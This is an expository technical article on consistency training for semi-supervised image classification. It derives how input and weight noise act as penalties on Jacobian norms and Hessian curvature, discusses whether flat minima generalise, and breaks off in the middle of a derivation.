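# Consistency training as an implicit penalty on Jacobian norms and sharpness, and whether flat minima generalise

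## Background: consistency training, Jacobians and flat minima

Consistency training trains a neural network to keep its output nearly the same when its input or weights change slightly. It became popular in image recognition as a way to learn from unlabelled images. Even when the right label for a photograph is unknown, the same photograph shifted by two pixels almost certainly has the same label, so training can penalise the network for giving different outputs for the two.

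It is clearer that consistency training helps than why it helps. In *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018) proposed an explanation based on derivatives. If a model's output barely changes under small perturbations of its inputs or weights, the corresponding derivatives are small. Some evidence suggests that small derivatives with respect to the inputs tend to accompany good performance on new data. Small derivatives with respect to the weights tend to mean that training has ended in a flat region of the loss. Many researchers think models in flat regions generalise better, though others dispute this.

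### A network and its derivatives

Write a classifier as a function $f(x, w)$. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers (3,072 of them for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels), and $w$ is the list of $p$ weights that training adjusts. The output has $k$ entries, one per class. The network first computes raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$, and a final operation, the softmax, turns them into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

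$$f_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The input Jacobian $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, $\partial f_i / \partial x_j$, so it has $k$ rows and $d$ columns. The weight Jacobian $J_w$ is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights, $\partial f_i / \partial w_j$, with $k$ rows and $p$ columns, and $p$ often runs to millions. Both are local: a different image or a different setting of the weights gives different matrices. The usual way to express the size of a Jacobian as one number is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of its entries:

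$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2$$

The toy model $f = w_1 w_2 x$ has one input, two weights and a single output with no softmax. At $x = 1$ and $w = (2, 3)$, the output is 6.

- $J_x = w_1 w_2 = 6$, with squared norm 36. Raising $x$ to 1.01 raises the output to 6.06.
- $J_w = (w_2 x,\; w_1 x) = (3, 2)$, with squared norm 13. Raising $w_1$ to 2.01 raises the output to 6.03.

Sensitivity measured on the probabilities, rather than on the raw scores, depends partly on how confident the network is. With two classes, the derivative of a probability $q$ with respect to its own score is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when $q = 0.99$. So $J_x$ can be small at an image either because the scores hardly respond to the pixels or because the network is already very confident.

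### Sharp and flat minima

Training lowers a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Theoretical work often instead uses squared loss, the squared distance between the output and a target, because its derivatives are simpler.

At a minimum, the slope of the loss is zero in every weight direction, but the curvature can differ between nearby minima. The Hessian $H$ is the $p \times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, also equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so it measures the total curvature over all weight directions. A minimum is sharp when the trace is large, so that a small step in the weights raises the loss a lot, and flat when the trace is small. In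 the toy case, with a target of 6 and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-6)^2$, the curvatures along $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 9 and 4, so the trace is 13, which equals the squared norm of $J_w$. In a real network, the trace and the squared norm can differ by a residual term that depends on the errors.

Curvature is of interest because large networks can usually fit every training example exactly, which is called interpolation, and can do so with many different settings of their weights. (A network with unrestricted outputs can reach zero squared loss, but one with softmax outputs can only approach zero cross-entropy, since no probability reaches 1.) *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) starts from the observation that solutions that fit the training data perfectly can differ dramatically in how well they do on new data, so the training loss is not enough to choose between them.

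The quantity that matters is the population loss, the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source as the training data. The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training data and performance on such unseen data:

$$\text{gap} = L_{\text{population}}(w) - L_{\text{train}}(w)$$

When the training loss is zero, the generalisation gap equals the population loss. If flatter solutions have smaller gaps, then a training method that tends to reach flat minima can find a better solution without using test data.

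Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, built a method directly on that hope, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which minimises the worst training loss within a ball of radius $\rho$ around the current weights:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; L_{\text{train}}(w + \epsilon)$$

In practice, each SAM step moves a distance $\rho$ up the gradient to estimate the worst nearby point, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. SAM explicitly optimises for flatness, which is a side effect of consistency training according to the 2018 account.

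### Learning from unlabelled data

Consistency training comes from semi-supervised learning, which uses a small set of labelled examples together with a larger set of unlabelled ones. Typically 1 to 10 per cent of the examples are labelled (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020, *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*). Unlabelled images carry no information about class names, so they can help only if the distribution of images is related to their classes. The usual assumption, called the cluster assumption, is that inputs in the same dense cluster tend to share a class, so the boundary between classes should run through sparse regions. If the boundary passes close to an image, a small perturbation can move the image across it and change the prediction. Consistency training penalises such changes, which pushes the boundary away from the data without needing labels.

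A second assumption concerns which perturbations to use. Real images occupy a low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pixel patterns, called the data manifold. Adding random noise to the pixels mostly moves an image off this manifold, whereas shifting or flipping a photograph gives another plausible photograph. Practical methods rely on shifts and flips, but the cleanest mathematical results are for random noise.

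The loss has two parts. With $D_L$ for the labelled data, $D_U$ for the unlabelled data and $y$ for a label,

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y) \in D_L} \ell_{\text{CE}}(w, x, y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x \in D_L \cup D_U} \ell_{\text{cons}}(w, x)$$

where $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, $\ell_{\text{cons}}$ is the consistency loss and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In its squared form the consistency loss is

$$\ell_{\text{cons}}(w, x) = \| f(x', w') - g(x'', w'') \|^2$$

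Here $x'$ and $x''$ are two perturbed versions of the same input. The student $f$ is the network being trained, and the teacher $g$ is the network whose output the student must match. Both $w'$ and $w''$ may include perturbations of the weights. If the student's probabilities for an image are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the teacher's are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the loss is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.02, regardless of the image's true label.

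The consistency loss ignores the right answer, which is the method's main weakness as well as its appeal. A network that outputs the same probabilities for every image has zero consistency loss and a zero input Jacobian, but it is useless. Only the cross-entropy on the labelled examples rules it out. Low sensitivity can therefore be good only among networks that also fit the labels.

### Three methods

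*Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) introduced the Π model, which uses the network as its own teacher. Each image goes through the network twice, with fresh random shifts, noise and dropout each time, and the consistency loss is the squared difference between the two sets of probabilities. Dropout randomly silences units, which amounts to perturbing the weights. Laine and Aila started the weight $\lambda$ on the consistency loss at zero and raised it over the first 80 passes through the data, because raising it faster tended to trap the network in a degenerate solution that classified nothing meaningfully.

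In Mean Teacher, from Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, the teacher is a running average of the student. After each training step $t$ the teacher's weights become

$$w^{\text{teacher}}_t = \alpha\, w^{\text{teacher}}_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, w^{\text{student}}_t$$

with $\alpha = 0.999$ for most of training, so that the average reaches back roughly a thousand steps. Gradients flow only through the student, whereas in the Π model they flow through both passes. The averaged network is usually more accurate than the latest student, which matters because wrong targets can lock in: Tarvainen and Valpola warn that too much weight on a poor teacher's output stops the student from learning anything new.

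Virtual adversarial training, from Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, keeps the network as its own reference but replaces the random perturbation with the most damaging one of a given size:

$$r_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} \; D\big[f(x, w),\; f(x + r, w)\big]$$

where $D$ measures the divergence between two probability distributions. Since the comparison is with the network's own current prediction, the search needs no label, and an approximation makes it cheap enough to run at every training step. Miyato and colleagues wanted to fix a known defect of random noise, which smooths a network in most directions and can leave it very sensitive in a few. For the mathematics this is a real difference. Under a squared distance, small random noise measures the whole Frobenius norm of $J_x$, while the worst perturbation measures only its most sensitive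 direction.

Tarvainen and Valpola compared two consistency training methods with label-only training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, using similar 13-layer networks. The figures are test errors in per cent.

| Labelled images | Labels only | Π model | Mean Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 46.4 | 27.4 | 21.6 |
| 2,000 | 33.9 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
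| 4,000 | 20.7 | 13.2 | 12.3 |
| 50,000 (all) | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

The gains are large when labels are scarce, but their size depends considerably on the baseline. With the same 4,000 labels, Laine and Aila's label-only network had an error of 34.9 per cent, against 20.7 per cent here, which makes their improvement to 12.4 per cent look much larger.

The bottom row is hard to explain by smoothness or flatness alone. When every label is available, the consistency loss still penalises sensitivity, but it brings no benefit in this comparison. The true effect is probably not zero, since Laine and Aila found a small reduction in error (6.05 to 5.56 per cent), as did Tarvainen and Valpola on a dataset of house numbers (2.75 to 2.50). A fully labelled dataset may also leave less for any penalty to improve. Still, most of the gain seems to come from applying the penalty at thousands of extra images.

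Consistency losses are still used in 2026, in more varied settings. French, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CatchMonitor*, improved a classifier of fish species in trawler footage with a Mean Teacher loss on unlabelled images, but a similar approach did not help with outlining individual fish. Moving-average teachers also supply the targets in label-free pretraining, for instance on radar images in *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026) and on mass spectra in *dIon* (2026). For language models, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, reduced the effect of irrelevant prompt cues, such as a user's mistaken opinion, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found in two smaller models that correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The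 Jacobian argument assumes small perturbations, so it does not directly apply when the perturbation inserts a whole sentence. In vision, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning a large pretrained model on the labelled images alone often matched newer semi-supervised methods.

Consistency training is different from the "consistency models" used in image generation, which map every point on a path from noise to an image onto that image, so they can generate an image in one or a few steps.

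### The argument in four claims

Athiwaratkun and colleagues analysed a simplified Π model, in which the only perturbation is a small amount of Gaussian noise on the student's input or on its weights. Their argument comes to this:

1. Consistency under small input noise shrinks the input Jacobian $J_x$, because the consistency loss is, on average, proportional to $\|J_x\|_F^2$.
2. Consistency under small weight noise shrinks the weight Jacobian $J_w$ in the same way, and with it the Hessian trace, of which $\|J_w\|_F^2$ is one part. The minima that training finds are therefore flatter.
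3. A small $J_x$ goes with good generalisation.
4. Flatness goes with good generalisation.

We can derive the effect of tiny noise on the Jacobians with calculus, but the result may not describe real training. In practice, the perturbations are shifts, flips and dropout, and the loss on the labelled data is cross-entropy, whereas the derivation for the Hessian uses squared loss.

The claims about generalisation, by contrast, come from earlier theory and experiments that Athiwaratkun and colleagues cite. Their own practical proposal, to average a network's weights over the last stretch of training, relies more on measurements along the training path. Showing that small Jacobians and flat minima "go with" good generalisation also doesn't explain why consistency training works, because all three might follow from something else across many networks, such as the amount of training data. The explanation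 requires a causal link, in which reducing $J_x$ or the Hessian trace itself makes the network better on data it has not seen.

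## How input noise becomes a penalty on the input Jacobian

In the simplest version of the Π model, the student sees an image with a little noise added, and the teacher, which has the same weights, sees the clean image. Athiwaratkun and colleagues write the noisy input as $x + \epsilon z$, where $z$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\epsilon$ is small. With the weights left out of the notation, the consistency loss for one image is

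$$\ell(\epsilon) = \|f(x + \epsilon z) - f(x)\|^2$$

Averaged over the noise, this is close to $\epsilon^2 \|J_x\|_F^2$.

### The derivation

A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point using its derivatives there. Here it gives

$$f(x + \epsilon z) = f(x) + \epsilon J_x z + \tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\, q(z) + O(\epsilon^3)$$

where $q(z)$ collects the second derivatives: its $i$-th entry is $z^\top (\nabla^2 f_i)\, z$. Subtracting $f(x)$ and squaring leaves

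$$\ell(\epsilon) = \epsilon^2\, z^\top J_x^\top J_x z + \epsilon^3 (J_x z)^\top q(z) + O(\epsilon^4)$$

The $\epsilon^3$ term changes sign when $z$ becomes $-z$. Since $z$ and $-z$ are equally likely under Gaussian noise, this term averages to zero. Dividing by $\epsilon^2$ and letting $\epsilon$ go to zero leaves $z^\top J_x^\top J_x z$.

This expression is a one-sample estimate of a trace. For any square matrix $A$, $z^\top A z = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} z_i z_j$. The average of $z_i z_j$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal of $A$ survives the averaging. The trace of $J_x^\top J_x$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_x$. For a batch of $m$ images, each with its own noise,

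$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m z_i^\top J_x(x_i)^\top J_x(x_i)\, z_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat Q] = \mathbb{E}_x \|J_x\|_F^2$$

The method is cheap. Training never has to compute the Jacobian, only the network's outputs for two versions of each image.

It is also noisy. Along the eigenvectors of $J_x^\top J_x$, with eigenvalues $a_j$, the estimate for one image becomes $\sum_j a_j u_j^2$, where the $u_j$ are again independent standard Gaussians. Each $u_j^2$ has variance 2, so the sum has variance $2 \sum_j a_j^2 = 2\|J_x^\top J_x\|_F^2$. The Jacobian also differs from image to image, which adds a second source of variance:

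$$\text{Var}[\hat Q] = \frac{1}{m}\Big( \text{Var}_x\big[\|J_x\|_F^2\big] + 2\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|J_x^\top J_x\|_F^2\big] \Big)$$

Drawing $n$ noise samples per image divides the 2 by $n$ but does not reduce the variation between images. So, for a fixed number of noisy passes, using new images is better than repeating old ones.

The relative error hardly depends on the number of pixels. With ten class probabilities that sum to one, $J_x$ has at most nine independent rows, so the standard deviation of a single draw is between 0.47 and 1.41 times the quantity it estimates. Stochastic gradient descent can tolerate errors of this size because the gradient of $\hat Q$ is also unbiased.

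### A linear example

Take the linear map $f(x) = Wx$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Jacobian is $W$ at every input, so none of the estimator's variance comes from differences between inputs. The estimator's mean is the sum of the diagonal of $W^\top W$, which is 6. The squared entries of $W^\top W$ sum to 34, so the variance with $m$ samples is $68/m$. With one sample, the standard deviation is about 8.2, which is larger than the 6 being estimated. With 100 samples, it is 0.82.

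For a linear map the expansion has no further terms, so the result holds for noise of any size. The penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is weight decay, also called ridge regularisation. It is 6 whatever images we feed in, so a linear model learns nothing from unlabelled images here. Training with Gaussian noise can use information from unlabelled data only if the Jacobian varies with the input.

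Athiwaratkun and colleagues correctly remark in a footnote that the teacher's input can carry noise too, but they get a constant factor wrong. The difference of two independent unit Gaussians has variance 2, so it is distributed as $\sqrt{2}$ times a unit Gaussian, not 2 times one. The average loss with two noisy inputs is therefore $2\epsilon^2\|J_x\|_F^2$, not the $4\epsilon^2\|J_x\|_F^2$ that the footnote's factor would give. The weight $\lambda$ on the consistency loss can absorb the constant.

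### Noise that follows the data

Gaussian noise treats all directions in pixel space alike, but natural images vary in only some of them. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects a perturbation onto the tangent space of the data manifold at $x$, meaning the directions in which an image can change slightly and remain a plausible image. With noise $Pz$ in place of $z$, the same calculation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ z^\top P J_x^\top J_x P z \big] = \|J_x P\|_F^2$$

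so the penalty falls only on the Jacobian along the manifold. In the linear example, if the data lay on a horizontal line, the penalty would drop from 6 to 1, and the network could respond to vertical changes at no cost. On a vertical line it would be 5.

The distinction matters because unprojected noise hardly moves an input along the manifold. Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, point out that Gaussian noise in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold. If images could vary in 30 independent ways around a given photograph (an illustrative number), only about 1 per cent of the noise's squared length in 3,072 dimensions would lie along the manifold. On curved surfaces with known geometry, such as a rolled-up sheet, Jacobsen and colleagues found that models generalised better when trained with noise that followed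 the surface than with noise that didn't.

A more general version comes from Ghosh and Thiery (2021), in *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*. They consider any random transformation that, at small strength $\epsilon$, moves $x$ to $x + \epsilon D + O(\epsilon^2)$, where $D$ is a random direction that may depend on the image. The consistency loss divided by $\epsilon^2$ then tends to

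$$\mathbb{E}\|J_x D\|^2 = \text{tr}\big(\Gamma\, J_x^\top J_x\big), \qquad \Gamma = \mathbb{E}[D D^\top]$$

When $D$ averages to zero, $\Gamma$ is its covariance matrix. Setting $\Gamma = I$ recovers the plain Frobenius norm, and setting $\Gamma = P$ recovers the manifold version. A designer can also choose $\Gamma$ to penalise sensitivity to particular features. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) add the most noise to the features in a learned representation that correlate most strongly with the label, on the theory that these are often shortcuts such as background colour. Their penalty on each feature's column of the Jacobian is proportional to the square of the feature's correlation with the label.

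### How the penalty uses unlabelled images

Ghosh and Thiery also worked out which function the penalty favours. Suppose that $u$ gives coordinates on the data manifold, that the perturbations are small Gaussian steps in $u$, and that unlabelled data are plentiful, with density $\mu(u)$. Among all functions that fit the labels exactly, the consistency loss then favours the one with the smallest

$$\int \|\nabla f(u)\|^2\, \mu(u)\, du$$

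The weight $\lambda$ does not affect this choice. Ghosh and Thiery state that the solution is harmonic away from the labelled points, meaning that $\Delta f = 0$ there, where the Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$ in each coordinate. At each of these points, a harmonic function equals its average over any small sphere centred there. The solution is exactly harmonic only if the data density $\mu$ is uniform. In general, it satisfies $\nabla \cdot (\mu \nabla f) = 0$.

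Unlabelled data are useful because they supply the density $\mu$. In one dimension, the condition makes the slope of $f$ proportional to $1/\mu$, so $f$ changes fastest where there are fewest images. For example, two labelled points with values 0 and 1 might lie at the ends of an interval whose middle third has a tenth of the image density of the outer thirds. The slope is then ten times larger in the middle third, and about 83 per cent of the change from 0 to 1 happens there. A penalty on derivatives averaged over the data therefore implies the cluster assumption, that class boundaries run through sparse regions.

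A constant function has zero penalty, so the method relies on the labels to rule it out. In three or more dimensions, a few isolated labels do so only weakly. A spike of radius $r$ around a labelled point has a slope of about $1/r$ and fills a volume of about $r^s$ in $s$ dimensions, so it adds about $r^{s-2}$ to the penalty, which goes to zero as the spike narrows. A function that is constant except for a thin spike at each label can therefore fit the labels with almost no penalty. Ghosh and Thiery's worked example avoids this because its labelled points sit along two opposite edges of a square, and there the Π model learned the expected straight ramp. Real networks probably don't form such spikes easily, but if so, the method's success is partly due to the architecture and the training procedure. Ghosh and Thiery had to average the consistency loss separately over labelled and unlabelled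 images, because the few labelled ones were otherwise outweighed. Separate averaging also increases the penalty on a spike at a labelled image.

### Divergences between probabilities

Many methods compare the two outputs with a divergence between probability distributions instead of a squared distance. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) used a small-noise expansion of a KL consistency loss to argue that it makes predictions stable around each image. Jamoussi and Kountouris (2026), in *Explaining f-Divergence-Based Regularization via Local Curvature and Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, treat a whole family, the f-divergences, each defined by a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1) = 0$:

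$$D_\phi(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i q_i\, \phi(p_i / q_i) \;\approx\; \frac{\phi''(1)}{2} \sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

For the KL divergence, $\phi''(1) = 1$. The approximation is decent even for fairly large changes. If the probabilities move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it gives 0.032, while the exact value is 0.027.

A small change $\Delta x$ in the input changes the probabilities by $J_x \Delta x$, and a small change $\delta$ in the weights changes them by $J_w \delta$. Substituting these gives an input form and a weight form:

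$$\frac{\phi''(1)}{2}\, \Delta x^\top J_x^\top \text{diag}(1/f)\, J_x\, \Delta x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\phi''(1)}{2}\, \delta^\top F \delta, \quad F = J_w^\top \text{diag}(1/f)\, J_w$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how fast the predicted distribution changes with the weights. With Gaussian input noise, the average KL penalty is $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2} \sum_{i,j} (\partial f_i/\partial x_j)^2 / f_i$. This is the squared Frobenius norm of the input Jacobian with each row's contribution divided by the probability of its class, so a given change in probability adds more to the penalty when the class is improbable.

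To this order, f-divergences differ only by the constant $\phi''(1)$. For a skewed version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with a mixture of the two, the constant is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ sets the mixture. It is largest at $\alpha = \tfrac12$, where the method also did best in Jamoussi and Kountouris's experiments. They acknowledge that this kind of analysis cannot show which family of divergences to prefer, since the differences appear only in higher-order terms.

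### Noise on the labelled loss

Adding noise to the inputs is much older than consistency training. The traditional method leaves the label in place and trains the network to predict it from a noisy input. For a loss $\ell$ with slopes $g_i$ and second-derivative matrix $H_\ell$ with respect to the network's outputs, the average over the noise is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon z), y\big) \approx \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\Big[ \text{tr}\big(J_x^\top H_\ell J_x\big) + \sum_i g_i\, \Delta f_i \Big]$$

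Pal and colleagues train with both kinds of noise loss, and their theorem shows how the two differ. The labelled loss weights the Jacobian by the curvature of the loss and adds a term with the second derivatives of $f$, whose sign depends on the errors. This term can be negative, so it does not act as a penalty on roughness when a network is far from fitting its data. The squared consistency loss is a cleaner penalty because it contributes only $\epsilon^2 \|J_x\|_F^2$, and it needs no label.

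Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, argued that this awkward term can be dropped. For the loss $\tfrac12\|f - y\|^2$, the matrix $H_\ell$ is the identity and $g_i = f_i - y_i$. With plentiful data and a flexible network, the best $f(x)$ differs from the average label at $x$ only by something of order $\epsilon^2$. The second-derivative term, which already carries a factor $\epsilon^2$, is then of order $\epsilon^4$. Individual errors may be large, as long as they average out. What remains is $\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}\|J_x\|_F^2$, an example of Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the squared derivatives of a function. (Bishop prints the second-derivative term with a stray factor of $\tfrac12$, which Jacobsen and colleagues repeat.)

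Bishop's argument for dropping the second-derivative term has a gap. The term is tiny at the solution, but its gradient is not, and that gradient helps determine the solution. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a full period and the target is $\cos x$. To order $\epsilon^2$, training with noise gives $(1 - \epsilon^2/2)\cos x$, while minimising the error plus Bishop's simplified penalty gives $(1 - \epsilon^2)\cos x$, which is twice as much shrinkage. So the equivalence in Bishop's title holds for the form of the penalty but not its strength. The simplification is safer for a large network that can fit every example exactly in many ways, because the second-derivative term is zero for every solution with zero error. Among those solutions, the noise favours the one with the smallest Jacobian.

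For cross-entropy with separate yes-or-no outputs, Bishop's penalty divides each squared derivative by $f_i(1 - f_i)$. A KL consistency loss on such outputs gives exactly the same penalty, because the KL divergence from the clean prediction to the noisy one equals the cross-entropy of the noisy prediction, with the clean prediction as its label, minus a quantity that the noise does not affect. KL consistency is therefore noise training with the network's own clean predictions as soft labels. The second-derivative term vanishes because the clean prediction equals its label.

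Stronger or less symmetric noise adds other terms. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, carried Bishop's expansion to higher orders and found a penalty on the network's second derivatives. They also found that this penalty can be controlled separately by penalising the Jacobian at noisy inputs. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) applies a similar expansion to impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. This noise does not average to zero, so a term in the gradient of the loss remains alongside the curvature term. It is doubtful how far the expansion applies here, because impulse noise makes large changes to the few pixels it affects.

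### Blocking the gradient through the teacher

So far the derivation has treated the consistency loss as an ordinary function of the weights. Many implementations instead treat the teacher's output as a fixed target and block the gradient through it. This changes the weight update but not the value of the loss. Ghosh and Thiery define their Π model this way and give the teacher a clean input.

For a single output, the gradient through the student alone is $2\,[f(x+\epsilon z) - f(x)]\, \nabla_w f(x + \epsilon z)$. Expanding both factors and averaging over the noise gives, at order $\epsilon^2$,

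$$\epsilon^2 \Big[ \nabla_w \|\nabla_x f\|^2 + (\Delta f)\, \nabla_w f \Big]$$

With several outputs, we sum the terms over them. The first term is the gradient of the Jacobian penalty, and the Laplacian term is extra. If the loss doesn't block the gradient through the teacher, that gradient contributes the Laplacian term with a minus sign, and the two cancel. The gap in Bishop's argument appears here again, because a term can be zero and still have a nonzero gradient.

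The extra term can even make the function steeper. Suppose $f = w \cos x$ with $w > 0$, and a training point is at the peak, $x = 0$. The derivative with respect to $x$ is zero there, so the true penalty does not change $w$. But the blocked loss trains the student to raise its outputs near the peak to the height of the peak, which it can do only by increasing $w$. Averaged evenly over a whole period, the update shrinks $w$, at half the strength of the true penalty.

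With uneven data of density $\mu$, blocking the gradient through the clean teacher means that updates to a fully flexible function stop when $\nabla \cdot (\mu^2 \nabla f) = 0$. In the earlier interval example, blocking raises the share of the function's change that happens in the sparse middle third from 83 to 98 per cent. It therefore strengthens the preference for boundaries in sparse regions, but the method no longer minimises the average squared Jacobian.

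If both branches have independent noise, blocking the gradient through one of them halves the average gradient without changing its direction, and a larger $\lambda$ makes up for the difference. This is because the student's and the teacher's inputs are interchangeable, so each branch contributes half of the gradient on average. The result holds for noise of any size, as long as the two networks have the same weights. Google's *mean_teacher.py* (2019) augments the two inputs separately, blocks the gradient through the teacher, and averages the squared difference of the probabilities over the classes. The file *oil/utils/losses.py*, in the GitHub repository *mfinzi/pristine-ml*, includes some losses that send gradients to one branch only and others that send them to both, so a reader has to check the code to know which calculation applies.

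In Mean Teacher, the two networks have different weights, so the loss does not go to zero as the noise does. The loss also pulls the student towards the running average of its own past weights. Ghosh and Thiery show that, in the limit of a small learning rate, this extra pull disappears if training converges, because the average catches up with the student. In that limit, Mean Teacher has the same fixed points as the Π model.

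Blocking a gradient can also be harmless when it would pass through a perturbation that already changes the outputs as much as any of its length can. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) looks for such a perturbation of the weights, with length $\rho$. To second order, the change it produces is $\tfrac12 \rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Treating the perturbation as fixed still gives the exact gradient of this quantity, because rotating the perturbation slightly has no first-order effect.

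### Where the derivation stops applying

A network can lower its input Jacobian by becoming more confident, without moving its class boundary. If a two-class network has a gap of 1 between its raw scores at some image, multiplying all scores by ten leaves every predicted class the same but shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities at that image about 430-fold, and the squared penalty by a factor of nearly 190,000. Exactly on the boundary, the derivatives grow tenfold. For a very confident network, nearly all of the penalty therefore comes from images close to the boundary. This is useful if it pushes the boundary into a sparse region, but in thousands of dimensions a boundary can also pass between the training images without following the true division between classes. A KL penalty falls less as confidence grows. For the same sensitivity of the scores, going from an undecided prediction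 to 99 per cent confidence reduces the KL penalty only about 25-fold, compared with about 640-fold for the squared penalty.

The more serious problem is that real augmentations are large. Ghosh and Thiery note that shifting an image is a highly non-linear operation on its pixels, and that the linear approximation works only for very small shifts. For example, shifting a row with one bright pixel, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), two places to the right gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The linear approximation, using the average slope across neighbouring pixels, gives (0, −1, 1, 1, 0), which has two bright pixels in the wrong places and one pixel with negative brightness. A horizontal flip has no small version, so the derivation doesn't cover it.

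Even for tiny shifts, the penalty would be far from the full Frobenius norm, because horizontal and vertical shifts move an image in only two directions. $\Gamma$ therefore has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, and the other 3,070 directions in a small colour image go unpenalised. For this reason, Ghosh and Thiery recommend richer transformations, such as elastic distortions and changes of pixel intensity. They see the failure of the linear approximation as an advantage of consistency training, because a Jacobian penalty constrains the network only near each image, whereas training with real shifts compares its outputs at two plausible images some distance apart on the curved manifold. If that is right, the Jacobian explains less of the method's success than the 2018 argument suggests.

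The 2018 experiments are consistent with this. Athiwaratkun and colleagues removed the Gaussian input noise from their 13-layer network because the network generalised better without it. They therefore trained it without the perturbation for which the derivation is exact, and relied on shifts and flips to perturb the inputs.

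## How weight noise becomes a penalty on the Hessian

If the noise goes on the weights instead of the image, the calculation hardly changes. The student has weights $w + \epsilon z$, where $z$ now holds $p$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The teacher keeps the weights $w$, and both networks see the same image. To first order the output changes by $\epsilon J_w z$, so the average consistency loss is

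$$\mathbb{E}_z\|f(x, w+\epsilon z) - f(x, w)\|^2 = \epsilon^2 \|J_w\|_F^2 + O(\epsilon^4)$$

This penalty has no effect on the training of a linear model. For $f(x) = Wx$ with $k$ outputs, $\|J_w\|_F^2 = k\|x\|^2$, which does not depend on $W$. Input noise, by contrast, acts as weight decay on the same model. Weight noise can influence training only if $J_w$ depends on the weights, as it does in a network with two or more layers.

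The estimate is noisier if a whole batch runs through the same perturbed network. When each of $m$ images gets separate noise, the variance falls as $1/m$. If they all share one draw $z$, the estimate tends to $z^\top G z$ as the batch grows, where $G = \mathbb{E}_x[J_w^\top J_w]$, and this limit still has variance $2\|G\|_F^2$. Dropout normally avoids this by drawing a new mask for each image.

### Splitting the Hessian

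For the squared loss $\tfrac12\|f - y\|^2$, the gradient with respect to the weights is $J_w^\top (f - y)$. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

$$H = J_w^\top J_w + \sum_{i=1}^k (f_i - y_i)\, \nabla^2 f_i, \qquad \text{tr}\, H = \|J_w\|_F^2 + \sum_{i=1}^k (f_i - y_i)\, \text{tr}\, \nabla^2 f_i$$

The Gauss-Newton term, $J_w^\top J_w$, comes from the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and the residual term comes from the second derivatives multiplied by the errors. If the network fits every training example exactly, the residual term is zero and the Hessian trace equals the average of $\|J_w\|_F^2$ over those examples, so the weight-noise penalty is a penalty on sharpness as measured by the trace.

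Athiwaratkun and colleagues give this formula for the loss without the factor $\tfrac12$, but the Hessian of that loss is twice as large in both terms. The error does not affect their argument, because the weight $\lambda$ on the consistency loss is adjustable, though it matters to anyone checking the formula against measured losses.

### The average rise along a random ray

The trace also has a direct meaning as a measure of flatness. Take a random ray from $w$ in a direction $v$, drawn uniformly from all vectors of length 1, and expand the loss at distance $s$:

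$$L(w + sv) = L(w) + s\, v^\top \nabla L + \tfrac{s^2}{2}\, v^\top H v + O(s^3)$$

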